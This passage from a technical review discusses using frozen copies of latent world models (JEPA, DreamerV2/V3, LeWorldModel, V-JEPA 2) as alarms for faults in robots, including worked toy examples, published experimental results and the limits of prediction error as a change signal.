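| What happened | Saved encoder, saved predictor | Saved encoder, live predictor | Live encoder, saved predictor | Live encoder, live predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning (w = 1, c = −1) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Absorption (w = −1, c = 1) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Collapse (w = c = 0) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
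| Drift to w = c = −1, controls normal | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Without a saved model, an operator would have only the last column, which is zero in every row. The first column shows whether the world has changed, because neither part of the saved pair it uses has trained since.

The two mixed pairs show which part of the model adjusted. After learning, the new rule is in the live predictor, so that predictor also works with the saved encoder. After absorption, the live encoder has changed so that the saved predictor fits its latents perfectly. After collapse, neither live part works with a saved partner. Drift also gives high errors in both mixed pairs, because the live encoder and predictor have changed together and now fit only each other, but the saved pair still forecasts correctly.

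Real outcomes will often fall between these rows. For example, when the encoder learns half as fast as the predictor and gradients flow through both branches, training after the reversal ends at w = 0.33 and c = −0.33. The four errors are then 4, 0.44, 1.78 and 0, which suggests learning with some loss of scale.

Transitions recorded before the change provide a further check. A live model that has learned or absorbed the reversal has an error of 4 on them, because it now predicts that +1 moves the agent left. A collapsed model has zero error on both old and new transitions. A model that encodes position can't achieve this without memory, because the same action from the same position led to different places before and after the change. With memory, it might infer from recent events which rule applies.

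The test compares two models at one moment, so it can't recover the order of events. Suppose the live model learns the new rule, and its encoder later drifts into a mirror image while the predictor adjusts to match. The model ends at w = −1 and c = 1, exactly as if it had absorbed the change. The test is therefore best run soon after an alarm, with a few checkpoints saved along the way.

### Crossing large networks

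Large networks need more care because their latents can rotate in many directions. For example, suppose both controls are reversed for the agent on the plane, and the live model learns the new rule while its latents also turn by 90 degrees. The four errors are then 8, 4, 4 and 0. Pure learning would have given 8, 0, 8 and 0, and pure absorption would have given 8, 8, 0 and 0. The result is exactly halfway between the two.

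The operator can first remove the rotation by using Procrustes analysis to align the live latents with the saved ones. The operator then uses this alignment to convert the live predictor's inputs and outputs. In this example, the errors become 8, 0, 8 and 0, as they should for learning.

But the same correction also makes absorption look like learning. On the line, flipping the sign of an absorbed model's latents changes w = −1, c = 1 into w = 1, c = −1. The two models make the same forecasts about the world and differ only in how they represent it, so this isn't a flaw in the correction. The raw test suits cases where another component, such as a reward network, depends on the old latents. The corrected test is better for checking whether the live model as a whole has the right rule. Both tests detect collapse, since no rotation can restore a latent that has shrunk to zero.

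Mixed pairs can also give a network inputs unlike any it was trained on. If a saved predictor receives such latents from the live encoder, its forecasts can be wrong in arbitrary ways. A high error would then show only that the encoder and predictor are no longer compatible. Ordinary drift may cause this long before the world changes, so the operator needs to run the test regularly in normal conditions to learn what mixed errors are normal.

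The errors are also in different units, because two of the pairs use the saved encoder's latents and two use the live encoder's. The operator should again divide each error by the variance of its target latents. If the live encoder has collapsed, the variance of its latents is close to zero, so the operator can detect the collapse from the variance alone.

No published study seems to have run all four pairs on a latent world model. In a related test, Niu and colleagues measured AdaJEPA's improvement in the original encoder's latent space.

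### Saved DreamerV2 models

Published tests of saved models show how well the first column of the table works in practice. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) used DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, to train agents in grid worlds, Atari games and simulated control tasks. They then stopped all training and moved each agent to an altered version of its environment for 300 episodes.

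DreamerV2 forecasts a probability distribution over latents instead of a single vector. It computes this forecast from its summary of the past, and computes a second distribution from that summary and the new image together. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the second distribution departs from the first, and serves as the latent prediction error.

The alarm has no threshold to tune, because the model computes one at each step. Write P for the distribution based on both h and x, and let h₀ be an empty summary, as if the agent had no past. The alarm goes off when

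KL(P ‖ forecast from h) > KL(P ‖ forecast from h₀) − KL(P ‖ estimate from h₀ and x)

The right-hand side measures how much closer the model gets to P when given the image alone than when given nothing. To use invented numbers, the surprise on the left might normally be 1 and the threshold on the right 10 − 3 = 7. After a change, the history is misleading and the image is hard to interpret, so the surprise might rise to 9 while the threshold falls to 10 − 6 = 4. If the threshold becomes negative, the alarm always goes off, because the surprise is a KL divergence and can't be below zero.

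The false-positive rate was at most 1% in every unaltered environment. An earlier method based on an ensemble of networks averaged false-positive rates of 28% on the control tasks and 31% on the Atari games. Detection varied much more. In the table, AUC is the chance that the score ranks a changed case above a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Environment | Change | AUC | Average delay in steps |
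|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | Actions flipped | 0.991 | 0.01 or less |
| Walking figure | Higher friction | 0.99 or more | 5.9 |
| *Seaquest* | Gravity | 0.949 | 45.8 |
| Standing humanoid | Lower friction | 0.748 | 59.8 |
| *Boxing* | One arm disabled | 0.708 | 52.6 |
| Running quadruped | Lower joint damping | 0.512 | 89.8 |
| Running quadruped | Higher joint damping | 0.507 | 112.9 |

The saved model detected flipped actions, the closest match to reversed controls on the line, almost at once, but its score was close to useless for the quadruped's joints. Freezing a model keeps training from erasing the evidence of a change, but the change is still hard to detect if it barely affects the model's error.

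The quality of the saved model also matters. In detecting each of three changes to the game *Freeway*, DreamerV2 had an AUC of at least 0.985, while a transformer-based world model scored between 0.68 and 0.88. Zollicoffer and colleagues link the difference to game states that the transformer had rarely met in training.

### Saved DreamerV3 models

In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) froze fully trained DreamerV3 agents and had them forecast 16 steps ahead at every step. They decoded each forecast and compared it with the actual observation, so the encoder doesn't supply the target, and the error is in sensor units, which are easier to interpret than latent units.

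One test raised gravity by 50% while a simulated figure was walking. The figure dropped to its knees, and each time it tried to stand and fell again, the error rose. Another test tripled the gear ratio of a robot arm's elbow while the arm was holding a ball in place. The smoothed error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0.

The second result is less reassuring than it looks because the error had already peaked at about 1.5 earlier in the same run, when the arm was picking up the ball and nothing was wrong. A fixed threshold above that peak would have missed the fault. The error in the elbow's rotation speed was much more distinctive. Domberg and Schildbach suggest monitoring individual quantities because some changes in their experiments didn't stand out from noise in the average.

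They also flew a real 600-gram quadcopter around a one-metre square and hit it with a broomstick. The error spiked, then returned to its earlier level once the quadcopter regained its balance. With a saved model, the alarm stops after a temporary disturbance ends, so its length gives some indication of whether the change is permanent. Before the flight, during the move from simulation to the real machine, the errors had already exposed flipped coordinate frames and mismatched control outputs, which are similar to the mirrored sensor and reversed controls on the line.

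The follow-up by the same researchers, which includes the car with socks, starts from a frozen DreamerV3 model and resumes training when an alarm goes off. In one experiment, they cut the speed of the three motors in a simulated four-legged robot's right hind leg to a third. Walking stabilised after about 5,000 steps, or four minutes, and the last of the successful runs finished training about 17,000 steps after the fault. By then the model's dynamics loss was lower than before the damage. An operator who saw only that loss might have concluded that the robot was in better condition than before. A saved copy of the original model would probably have continued to show the fault.

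### LeWorldModel's surprise test

Unlike Dreamer models, LeWorldModel doesn't learn to reconstruct observations, so it is a purer test of latent error. Maes and colleagues fed it three versions of each trajectory. One was unaltered, one had an object abruptly change colour, and one had objects teleport to random positions. They used three environments, which were TwoRoom, in which a dot moves between two rooms; PushT, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block; and OGBench-Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube. They ran the same test on DINO-WM and on PLDM, which trains its encoder with a loss derived from VICReg.

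The table shows which alterations significantly raised the error. None of the models trained during the test.

| Model | Encoder | TwoRoom | PushT | OGBench-Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | Trained with the predictor | Teleporting only | Teleporting only | Teleporting only |
| PLDM | Trained with the predictor | Both | Both | Weak, inconsistent rise |
| DINO-WM | Frozen DINOv2 | Both | Both | Neither |

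LeWorldModel's prediction error rose significantly after teleporting in all three environments (p < 0.01). Hristov and colleagues did not reproduce the result for colour in later experiments.

DINO-WM's failure on the cube is surprising, because a linear probe recovered the cube's position from its latents with a correlation of 0.991. DINO-WM represents an image as a grid of patches, and a small cube occupies few of them, so the cube's jump may have contributed little to the average error. Whatever the reason, a frozen encoder from a large pretrained model isn't automatically a better basis for an alarm than a small encoder trained on the task.

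Teleporting is also unusually easy to detect. If the agent on the line takes the action +1 at position 5 and lands at 12 instead of 6, the squared error is 36 for that one step, and then the old rule works again. A worn motor produces a much smaller error that persists, so success at detecting teleports is only indirect evidence about detecting motor wear.

### Prediction error over frozen image features

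Mouchon (2026), in *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, tested a simpler form of surprise, the error of a small predictor that learned to reconstruct an image's full latent from a partly hidden view. The frozen encoder was either DINOv2 or I-JEPA, an image version of JEPA. After the predictor trained on 10 to 400 image classes, its error separated familiar from new classes with an AUC of 0.93 to 1.0. When Mouchon used a threshold on the error to decide which images to store as new, the F1 score was 0.91.

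The ranking of familiar and new classes by error was nearly perfect, but the absolute difference was small, so a threshold has to be set precisely. Mouchon calibrated it on the familiar classes and didn't test what happens when those classes change. The results also come from a single training run. The experiment shows that error over frozen features can reveal an unfamiliar input. More importantly for an alarm, the images were unrelated photographs with no actions between them, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the error can also reveal an unfamiliar rule.

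Results from a second system in the same work support keeping the monitor separate from the model that acts. A frozen encoder scored how closely each concept matched what the system had learned, and these scores distinguished taught concepts from new ones with an AUC of 0.966. A live language model's ratings of its own knowledge of the same concepts did so much less well, with an AUC of 0.618. The encoder's score measures similarity, not prediction error, so the result applies to prediction error only by analogy.

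### Alarms in unfamiliar states

Sensitivity to unfamiliar inputs is a problem when the agent has gone somewhere new but the world hasn't changed. On the line, the saved model is equally accurate at every position because its formula is exact. But a neural network is reliable only in the kinds of situations its training data covered, and an agent that keeps learning will eventually encounter others.

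Zollicoffer and colleagues, for example, trained an agent in a grid world where it always walked from the left side, through a door, to a goal on the right. They then disabled the goal and counted a detection as correct only if it concerned the goal, which gave an accuracy of 0.49. They attribute many of the mistakes to views of the door that had always been possible but that the agent had no reason to seek out during training. Accuracy rose to 0.91 when the agent had trained from both sides of the door.

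Comparing the saved model's error with the live model's doesn't distinguish new places from new rules. The live model has learned about both, so in either case its error is low and the saved model's is high.

A separate measure of familiarity may help. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, added an autoencoder to a world model with a frozen DINOv2 encoder. The autoencoder trains on the latents of the training images and reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly. They used its reconstruction error to steer a planner away from states unlike those in the training images. With the best weight on this error for each task, this brought simulated rope, cloth and loose particles closer to their target shapes.

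An operator could monitor the agent by reading the two errors together. If the prediction error is high and the autoencoder's error is low, the agent is in a familiar kind of state and the rule has probably changed. If both are high, the cause is unclear, because a fault can put the agent in unfamiliar states, as when a walking robot falls over. Jing and Boularias used the score only for planning, so we don't know how well it would separate these cases.

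A more direct check is to return the agent to a familiar place and run a fixed sequence of actions. On the line, the agent could go back to position 0 and try +1 and −1. If the controls have reversed, the saved model's error is 4. If the agent has only moved somewhere new, the error returns to its baseline. The check interrupts the agent's work and isn't always safe with a machine that may be faulty, but it removes most of the ambiguity.

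### Ageing and cost

A saved model also becomes outdated even when nothing has gone wrong, because motors wear, cameras shift slightly, and people rearrange the furniture. In AWARE, a crane that moves to new but harmless working conditions may set off false alarms. AWARE suggests updating the reference data periodically, or keeping separate references for the machine and for its surroundings.

Li and colleagues found a version of this problem on a real robot arm, whose response to commands varied between recording sessions. They proved that a fault smaller than this variation can't be detected within one session, no matter how many runs the operator collects. A reference recording from the same session removes the limit. With such references, their frozen model estimated a 10-degree offset in the base joint as 10.1 degrees, although the arm's own joint sensors had not detected it. Correcting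 for the estimated offset reduced the error in reaching a target from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm. The arm must be free of faults when the reference is recorded, because any offset already present would become part of the reference.

A saved model takes up little memory, and monitoring with it requires far less computation than planning. LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters, which take up about 60 megabytes at four bytes each. Monitoring needs one encoding and one forecast per step. For each plan in PushT, LeWorldModel's planner evaluates 300 candidate action sequences, each five steps long, in each of up to 30 rounds. That is as many as 45,000 forecasts, compared with five to monitor the plan as the agent carries it out.

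A large pretrained encoder requires more compute. DINO-WM represents each observation with about 200 times as many tokens as LeWorldModel, and an agent that doesn't already use DINOv2 would have to run it just for the alarm. This could matter on a small drone, but for most robots that already plan with a world model, compute is a weak reason not to keep a saved copy.

### Refreshing a saved model

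An operator will eventually want to replace the saved model with a newer copy of the live model. This is risky because the live model may have already adjusted to a fault nobody noticed. For example, the controls on the line could reverse, and the live model's error could return to zero before the operator makes the copy.

| Saved model | Error while the controls are reversed | Error after someone repairs them |
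|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 0 |
| Copy made after learning | 0 | 4 |
| Copy made after absorption | 0 | 4 |
| Copy made after collapse | 0 | 0 |

After learning or absorption, the new copy treats the fault as normal, and repairing the fault sets off the alarm. After collapse, the new copy never responds to the controls.

Frequent refreshes can also hide a slow change. Suppose a motor on the line weakens by one percentage point a week, so that a command moves the agent 0.99 units after the first week, 0.98 after the second, and so on. The original model's error after n weeks is (0.01n)², which reaches a threshold of 0.04 in week 20. If the operator refreshes the saved model every week from a live model that has fully adapted, the error never exceeds 0.0001, so the alarm never goes off, even after a year, when the motor has lost about half its strength.

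A fixed schedule is therefore a poor way to decide when to refresh. If the saved model's error is still at its baseline, replacing it gains little. If the error has risen and the operator knows why, for example because a technician fitted a new gripper, a refresh makes sense. An unexplained rise is a reason to investigate first, since a refresh would remove the evidence.

The automatic system in the car experiments makes no such distinction. After an alarm, it trains on new data until its measures settle, and the adapted model becomes the reference for the next alarm. The car adapted this way when it moved from simulation to a real track, which took more than half an hour, and again after the researchers added the socks. This suits a robot that should cope by itself, but an operator who also wants to know about faults would have to log every alarm and keep the earlier models.

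Keeping the original model is the simplest protection against gradual change. It takes little storage, and in the example of the weakening motor, its error would still reflect the full loss of strength after a year. Harmless ageing will eventually add a lot to that error too, so the original model is more useful for occasional inspections than for a constant alarm.

The candidate also needs testing before it takes over. Standard deviations and probes can reveal lost information. The operator can check whether the error still responds to the controls by giving the predictor the opposite of each action, as Hristov and colleagues did. This doesn't require a real fault. A candidate could pass all these tests and still have learned a faulty rule, so the operator also has to check the machine itself, or test the candidate on recordings from when the machine was known to work.

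Updating only the predictor is often enough. Keeping the old encoder leaves the latents in the same units, so old and new errors remain comparable and any reward network still works. This doesn't help if the encoder never represented the feature that matters, such as a part added to the robot after training began.

The best training data for the new predictor depends on how much has changed. Yang compared agents that kept all their earlier experience after a change with agents that discarded most of it. After gravity doubled, agents that kept the data had an average score of 256 in the later part of the test, and the others averaged 459. After the motors lost half their strength, the averages were 173 and 467. But when gravity rose by only 50%, agents that kept the data recovered to about 900 and the others levelled off at about 716.

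Refreshing a model on recent data alone can also make it forget conditions that will return. In Mouchon's image experiments, a classifier on frozen DINOv2 features learned 50 groups of classes in turn. With no rehearsal of earlier groups, it still correctly classified 65.8% of images from the oldest groups. Rehearsing all groups raised this to about 84%, but rehearsing only the last five lowered it to 41.2%. A predictor may behave differently from a classifier, but if a robot works outdoors all year, a saved model refreshed only on its August recordings could raise false alarms when frost arrives.

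## What error in a frozen latent space can still miss

Once an operator freezes a healthy encoder, drift and further collapse can no longer affect the error. The error still measures change in the world only if the latent contains the information that the change affects, the predictor uses that information, and the error is higher for changed events than for unchanged ones. Each condition needs its own test, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for another.

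### Information, use and ranking

Each model in the table has a frozen encoder, and each fails in a different way.

| Frozen model | What fails | Fault | Normal error | Error after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent (x, 0) on the plane | The latent lacks y | Second control reversed | 0 | 0 |
| Latent x on the line, c = 0 | The predictor ignores the action | Controls reversed | 1 | 1 |
| Latent x on the line, c = 0.3 | The error ranks events wrongly | Motor dead | 0.49 | 0.09 |

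A probe for position scores a perfect 1 on the second and third models, so it detects neither problem. Reversing the controls raises the third model's error from 0.49 to 1.69, as a wrong action should. But the model underestimates every movement, so its forecast is closer to an agent that stays still than to one that moves normally, and a dead motor lowers the error.

### What the encoder never captured

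A frozen encoder also continues to leave out whatever it never learned to encode. Moving features are especially likely to be left out because, as Qiao and colleagues argued, latent prediction favours features that persist. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) tested this with images of a moving dot on a noisy background. The JEPA encoders recorded the dot's position well when the noise changed at every frame but failed when it stayed fixed, apparently because they had encoded the background and ignored the dot. Adding a second dot that never moved caused a similar drop in performance.

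*Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) found a similar failure in two contrastive models, which, like SimCLR, push the latents of different observations apart. In the extreme case, which *H-JEPA* (2026) calls slow-feature collapse, the latent depends only on the background and stays constant throughout an episode.

Inverse-dynamics encoders, like those Burda and colleagues tested, worked well with every kind of noise in the moving-dot experiments, but an alarm that uses one might miss a box that starts sliding by itself.

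A linear probe can also miss information that a latent holds. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of probe to judge whether videos were physically plausible. The videos came in similar-looking pairs that required opposite answers. With V-JEPA's frozen latents, a linear probe judged both videos correctly in 47.5% of pairs, while a probe that could compare moments in time did so in 95.0%. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) points out that a good probe score doesn't show that the model uses the information.

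### What the predictor does not use

Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Actions from One State*, tested LeWorldModel in TwoRoom, where a linear probe recovered the agent's position from the latents with an R² of 0.992. They also compared the outcomes of two actions taken from the same state. A linear readout of the difference between the real outcomes' latents predicted the physical difference with an R² of 0.47. The same readout scored −0.10 on the model's forecasts, worse than a constant guess. The real outcomes' latents held some information about how the actions' effects differed, but the forecasts did not encode it in the same form.

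Wu and colleagues trace the problem to the training data, which show only one action from each state. If an agent always acts the same way in a given situation, the predictor can learn what usually happens there without learning what the action does. Suppose the agent on the line always steps toward the centre, and the predictor forecasts that step from the position alone. Its errors at positions other than 0 are:

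| | Usual action | Opposite action |
|---|---|---|
| Normal controls | 0 | 4 |
| Reversed controls | 4 | 0 |

The alarm goes off when a healthy agent tries something new. It detects reversed controls at first, but stops once the agent learns to compensate by choosing the opposite action, even though the controls are still reversed.

Wu and colleagues supplied the missing comparison by returning a simulator to recorded states and running two actions from each. They trained the predictor to match the difference between the two outcomes. In TwoRoom, 1,000 such pairs added about 1% to the data. The score for predicted action effects rose from 0.26 to 0.71 with a frozen DINOv2 encoder, and from 0.01 to 0.21 with LeWorldModel's own encoder, also frozen. Because the encoder did not change in either case, the gains came from the predictor.

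These scores are consistent with the finding of Hristov and colleagues that reversing the action raises LeWorldModel's error. A forecast can get worse when the action is wrong and still change too much or too little in response to the action.

A predictor can also underestimate movement in general, like the one with c = 0.3. In *Frozen Flows Forget*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a robot world model built on a frozen DINOv2 encoder. In its forecasts, the object the robot was supposed to move never moved. Retraining the predictor on latent error made the object jump, with 68% of its movement in three steps. They blame sparse training targets (about five per demonstration of up to 275 frames) and a loss that compared only latents. Adding losses on decoded images improved the timing of the movement, but even in the better of two runs, the total movement in the picture was 29% of the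 real amount.

The variant with the lowest pixel error was also the most static. When many futures are possible, their average is blurred and nearly motionless, and predicting something close to it keeps the error low. Squared latent error has the same bias toward the average, so a low baseline error doesn't guarantee that the predictor has learned how things move.

### Impossible events with lower error

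The most direct test of ranking comes from Hristov and colleagues, who rendered videos of a falling sphere with Kubric, a simulation tool. Below the sphere was either a solid platform or a gap. The sphere then either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling, so each motion was possible in one setting and impossible in the other:

| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
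| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible |
| Gap | Impossible | Possible |

They made 256 configurations with different sphere sizes, positions, colours and camera angles. Each appeared in all four cases and in three colour versions, for a total of 3,072 clips. A large version of V-JEPA 2 received the first 12 frames of each clip and forecast the latents of the other 36. Within each configuration and colour version, the stopping and falling clips had the same first 12 frames, so the model made the same forecast for both and only the outcome differed.

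Stopping produced a higher average error than falling in both settings, even though stopping is the impossible event over the gap and falling is the impossible event on the platform. The impossible event therefore raised the error by 0.0069 over the gap but lowered it by 0.0067 on the platform, whereas an error that measured physical violations would have risen in both. The same reversal appeared when the colours were shifted throughout the clip. Averaging the two settings cancels any difference in how hard stopping and falling are to predict, and leaves an effect of only about 0.0001 for physical impossibility.

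Hristov and colleagues also used 24 separate configurations to choose the best single threshold, then applied it to the 256 test configurations. Balanced accuracy, in the last column, is the average of the share of possible clips passed and the share of impossible clips caught.

| Setting | Possible clips flagged | Impossible clips missed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 37.9% | 0.8% | 80.7% |
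| Solid platform | 100% | 45.7% | 27.1% |
| Both | 69% | 23.2% | 53.9% |

On the platform, this alarm flagged every sphere that landed normally. An operator who had tested it only over gaps might have missed this and accepted the alarm. Reversing its rule would help on the platform but make it fail over gaps.

This was a hard test for the alarm because V-JEPA 2 is a general video model and the threshold had to work in two quite different settings. The task is easier for a robot's own model, calibrated on normal runs in one workplace, and the data-centre alarm of Ward and colleagues did much better. The experiment covers only one kind of simulated event, but it shows that an error can respond consistently to something visible in a scene and still give the wrong indication of whether the event is possible.

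V-JEPA 2's latents may still contain physical information despite this result. On IntPhys 2, a benchmark of possible and impossible events, linear probes on the frozen latents classified 57.9% of clips correctly, compared with 50% for guessing and 50.0% for simple pixel statistics. The physical information was modest, and appearance was far easier to read from the latents. Probes identified which of four colour and brightness versions a clip was in with 97.7% accuracy.

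Changes in appearance also moved the latents further than changes in whether an event was possible. In the final layer, replacing a possible event with its impossible twin moved the latent by about 2% of the typical distance between unrelated videos, while a strong hue change moved it by 8%. Hristov and colleagues found little evidence that these distances explain the errors. Adding them to a formula based on the test conditions and simple image statistics raised its R² for the difference in error between impossible and possible events only from 0.771 to 0.774.

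### Still frames, colours and wrong actions

Some of the error has little to do with events. Hristov and colleagues took 192 simulated videos of objects colliding, toppling or being pushed by water. They split each video into 16-frame windows and made a still version of each window by repeating one of its frames. Although nothing moves in the still versions, a smaller V-JEPA 2 model had a higher average error on them than on the originals. On average, 84% of a video's original windows had an error no higher than that of their still versions.

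Changing the hue or darkening the picture throughout a window slightly lowered the average error. The encoder processed the whole window before the model made its forecast, so the forecast could have included information about the target. The results therefore may not carry over exactly to an alarm that uses only past frames. An operator still has reason to check whether dimmer lighting lowers the baseline error, because that could hide part of a fault.

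The earlier test with reversed actions is more encouraging, because the error rose in all three models. But in the two with a frozen encoder, the rise was small compared with other differences. The table shows DINO-WM's average errors on PushT.

| Scene | Average error |
|---|---|
| Still | 0.062 |
| Still, with the hue shifted by 60 degrees | 0.112 |
| Moving, predictor given the correct action | 0.219 |
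| Moving, predictor given the opposite action | 0.222 |

Switching from a still scene to a moving one raised the error about 50 times as much as giving the predictor the wrong action did. An alarm with one threshold for both kinds of scene would probably miss a reversed action, even though the predictor does use the action.

Recolouring the block in the agent's blue raised LeWorldModel's error by 0.49 more than recolouring it in an orange that changed the pixels by almost the same amount. This difference is larger than the 0.38 increase caused by reversing the action. Blue identifies the agent in this task, so the colour may carry useful information, but judged by the error alone, a block painted blue would still look like a serious control fault.

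Researchers sometimes want a model to be sensitive to appearance. *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (Khan, 2026) tested LeWorldModel on video from farm robots and counted sudden changes of brightness and colour as violations, alongside teleports and reversed time. Training with depth images widened the average gap between altered and normal clips from 0.067 to 0.120, but the share of clips classified correctly stayed at 78.7%. The gap for brightness jumps more than doubled, from 0.114 to 0.247. That increase is useful for testing whether outdoor light changes plausibly, but an operator looking for worn motors could find it a nuisance whenever a light comes on.

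### Error at the time and place of the event

Averaging the error over a whole image can hide a small event, as DINO-WM's failure on the cube suggested. Suppose a model divides each image into 196 patches, and a fault raises the error by 0.07 in four of them. The average rises by only 0.0014. If the error in each of the other 192 patches happens to be 0.002 lower, the average falls.

Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, measured how often this matters. They used matched videos of possible and impossible events, and marked when the relevant object first differed between the two and which patches the difference covered. A model passed if its error was higher for the impossible video. They scored each pair once with the error averaged over the whole picture and all forecast frames, and once with only the marked patches. One V-JEPA model, trained on video from cameras worn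 by young children, gave these results on 150 pairs:

| | Correct in the marked patches | Wrong in the marked patches |
|---|---|---|
| Correct over the whole picture | 47 | 19 |
| Wrong over the whole picture | 24 | 60 |

The local and global scores disagreed on 28.7% of pairs, but the local score was right on 71 pairs and the global score on 66, both less than half. Localising the error changed which pairs the model got right much more than how many it got right. These results are from an early version of the model, after 10,000 of 83,250 training steps, but its accuracy on this dataset was still near 50% at the end of training.

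The local score changed other models' results in different directions. On tests of whether objects move continuously, a model trained on large collections of ordinary video improved from about 68% to 73% with the local score. Another model, trained on children's head-camera video, fell from about 80% to 54%, which suggests that much of its apparent success came from elsewhere in the picture. Some of that evidence could still be legitimate, because these encoders mix information between patches, so an event can affect latents outside its own location.

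In one example, three of the four models had a lower error for the impossible video than for the possible one in the patches where the impossible event happened. Xu and Cai suggest that the possible video contained movement that the impossible one lacked. If so, this is the dead-motor problem again, and measuring the error in those patches does not solve it.

An operator doesn't know in advance where a fault will appear, so an alarm would have to compare every patch with its own baseline, which leads to more false alarms. If each of 196 patches independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, there would be at least one 86% of the time, so each patch would need a much stricter threshold.

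### Comparison with matched cases

Uneven difficulty matters less when each error is compared with the error on a closely matched video. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) compares videos that are identical except for the event that breaks the laws of physics, because the baseline error differs between settings.

Results from Garrido and colleagues show how much matching possible and impossible videos can help. On the private test set of the original IntPhys benchmark, the larger V-JEPA model's average error was higher for the possible video than for the impossible one in fewer than 0.3% of matched pairs. When the videos were paired at random instead, the possible video had the higher error 37% to 39% of the time. On the smaller development set, an impossible event raised the error by about 0.008, but the errors of possible videos varied between scenes with a standard deviation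 of about 0.016, which was enough to hide the event without matching.

Using the highest error in each video instead of the average reduced the unmatched figure to between 19% and 30%. The highest error makes a brief event easier to detect, but it is also more sensitive to passing glitches.

Matching clips has limits even in a laboratory. On IntPhys 2, which has more realistic scenes and hides objects for longer, V-JEPA 2 scored only about 58%, compared with 96% for people. The Kubric clips matched up to the moment of the event, but the ranking was still wrong for the platform clips. Comparing all four cases showed that prediction error followed the motion.

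For a robot, the closest match is usually an earlier normal run in the same place, with similar lighting and the same actions. Suppose the agent on the line crosses a smooth floor, where random variation adds 0.01 to the average squared error, and a rough floor, where it adds 6:

| Floor | Normal error | Error after a reversal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 0.01 | 4.01 | 4 |
| Rough | 6 | 10 | 4 |

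No single error threshold can detect reversals on both floors, because a reversal on the smooth floor produces less error than normal driving on the rough one. Subtracting each floor's baseline leaves an error of 4 on both, although the operator needs to average over more steps on the rough floor to detect it.

A matched baseline also makes an unusually low error informative. With c = 0.3, a dead motor lowers the error from 0.49 to 0.09. An alarm that responds to departures in either direction can detect this drop, but an ordinary alarm, which responds only to high error, would miss it.

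To check for reversed controls, the operator can use each observation as its own match and compute the error twice, once with the action the agent took and once with its opposite. If the opposite action keeps giving the lower error, the controls have probably reversed. On the line with w = c = 1, the errors after a reversal are 4 with the action taken and 0 with its opposite on a perfectly even floor, and they average 10 and 6 on the rough one. Both calculations use the same scene and target, so much of the effect of colour and difficulty cancels. The check doesn't help if the predictor ignores the action, and it isn't designed for faults such as a steady push.

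Matching also requires matched runs, which a robot in a new building does not have, and it cannot restore a feature that the encoder never captured.
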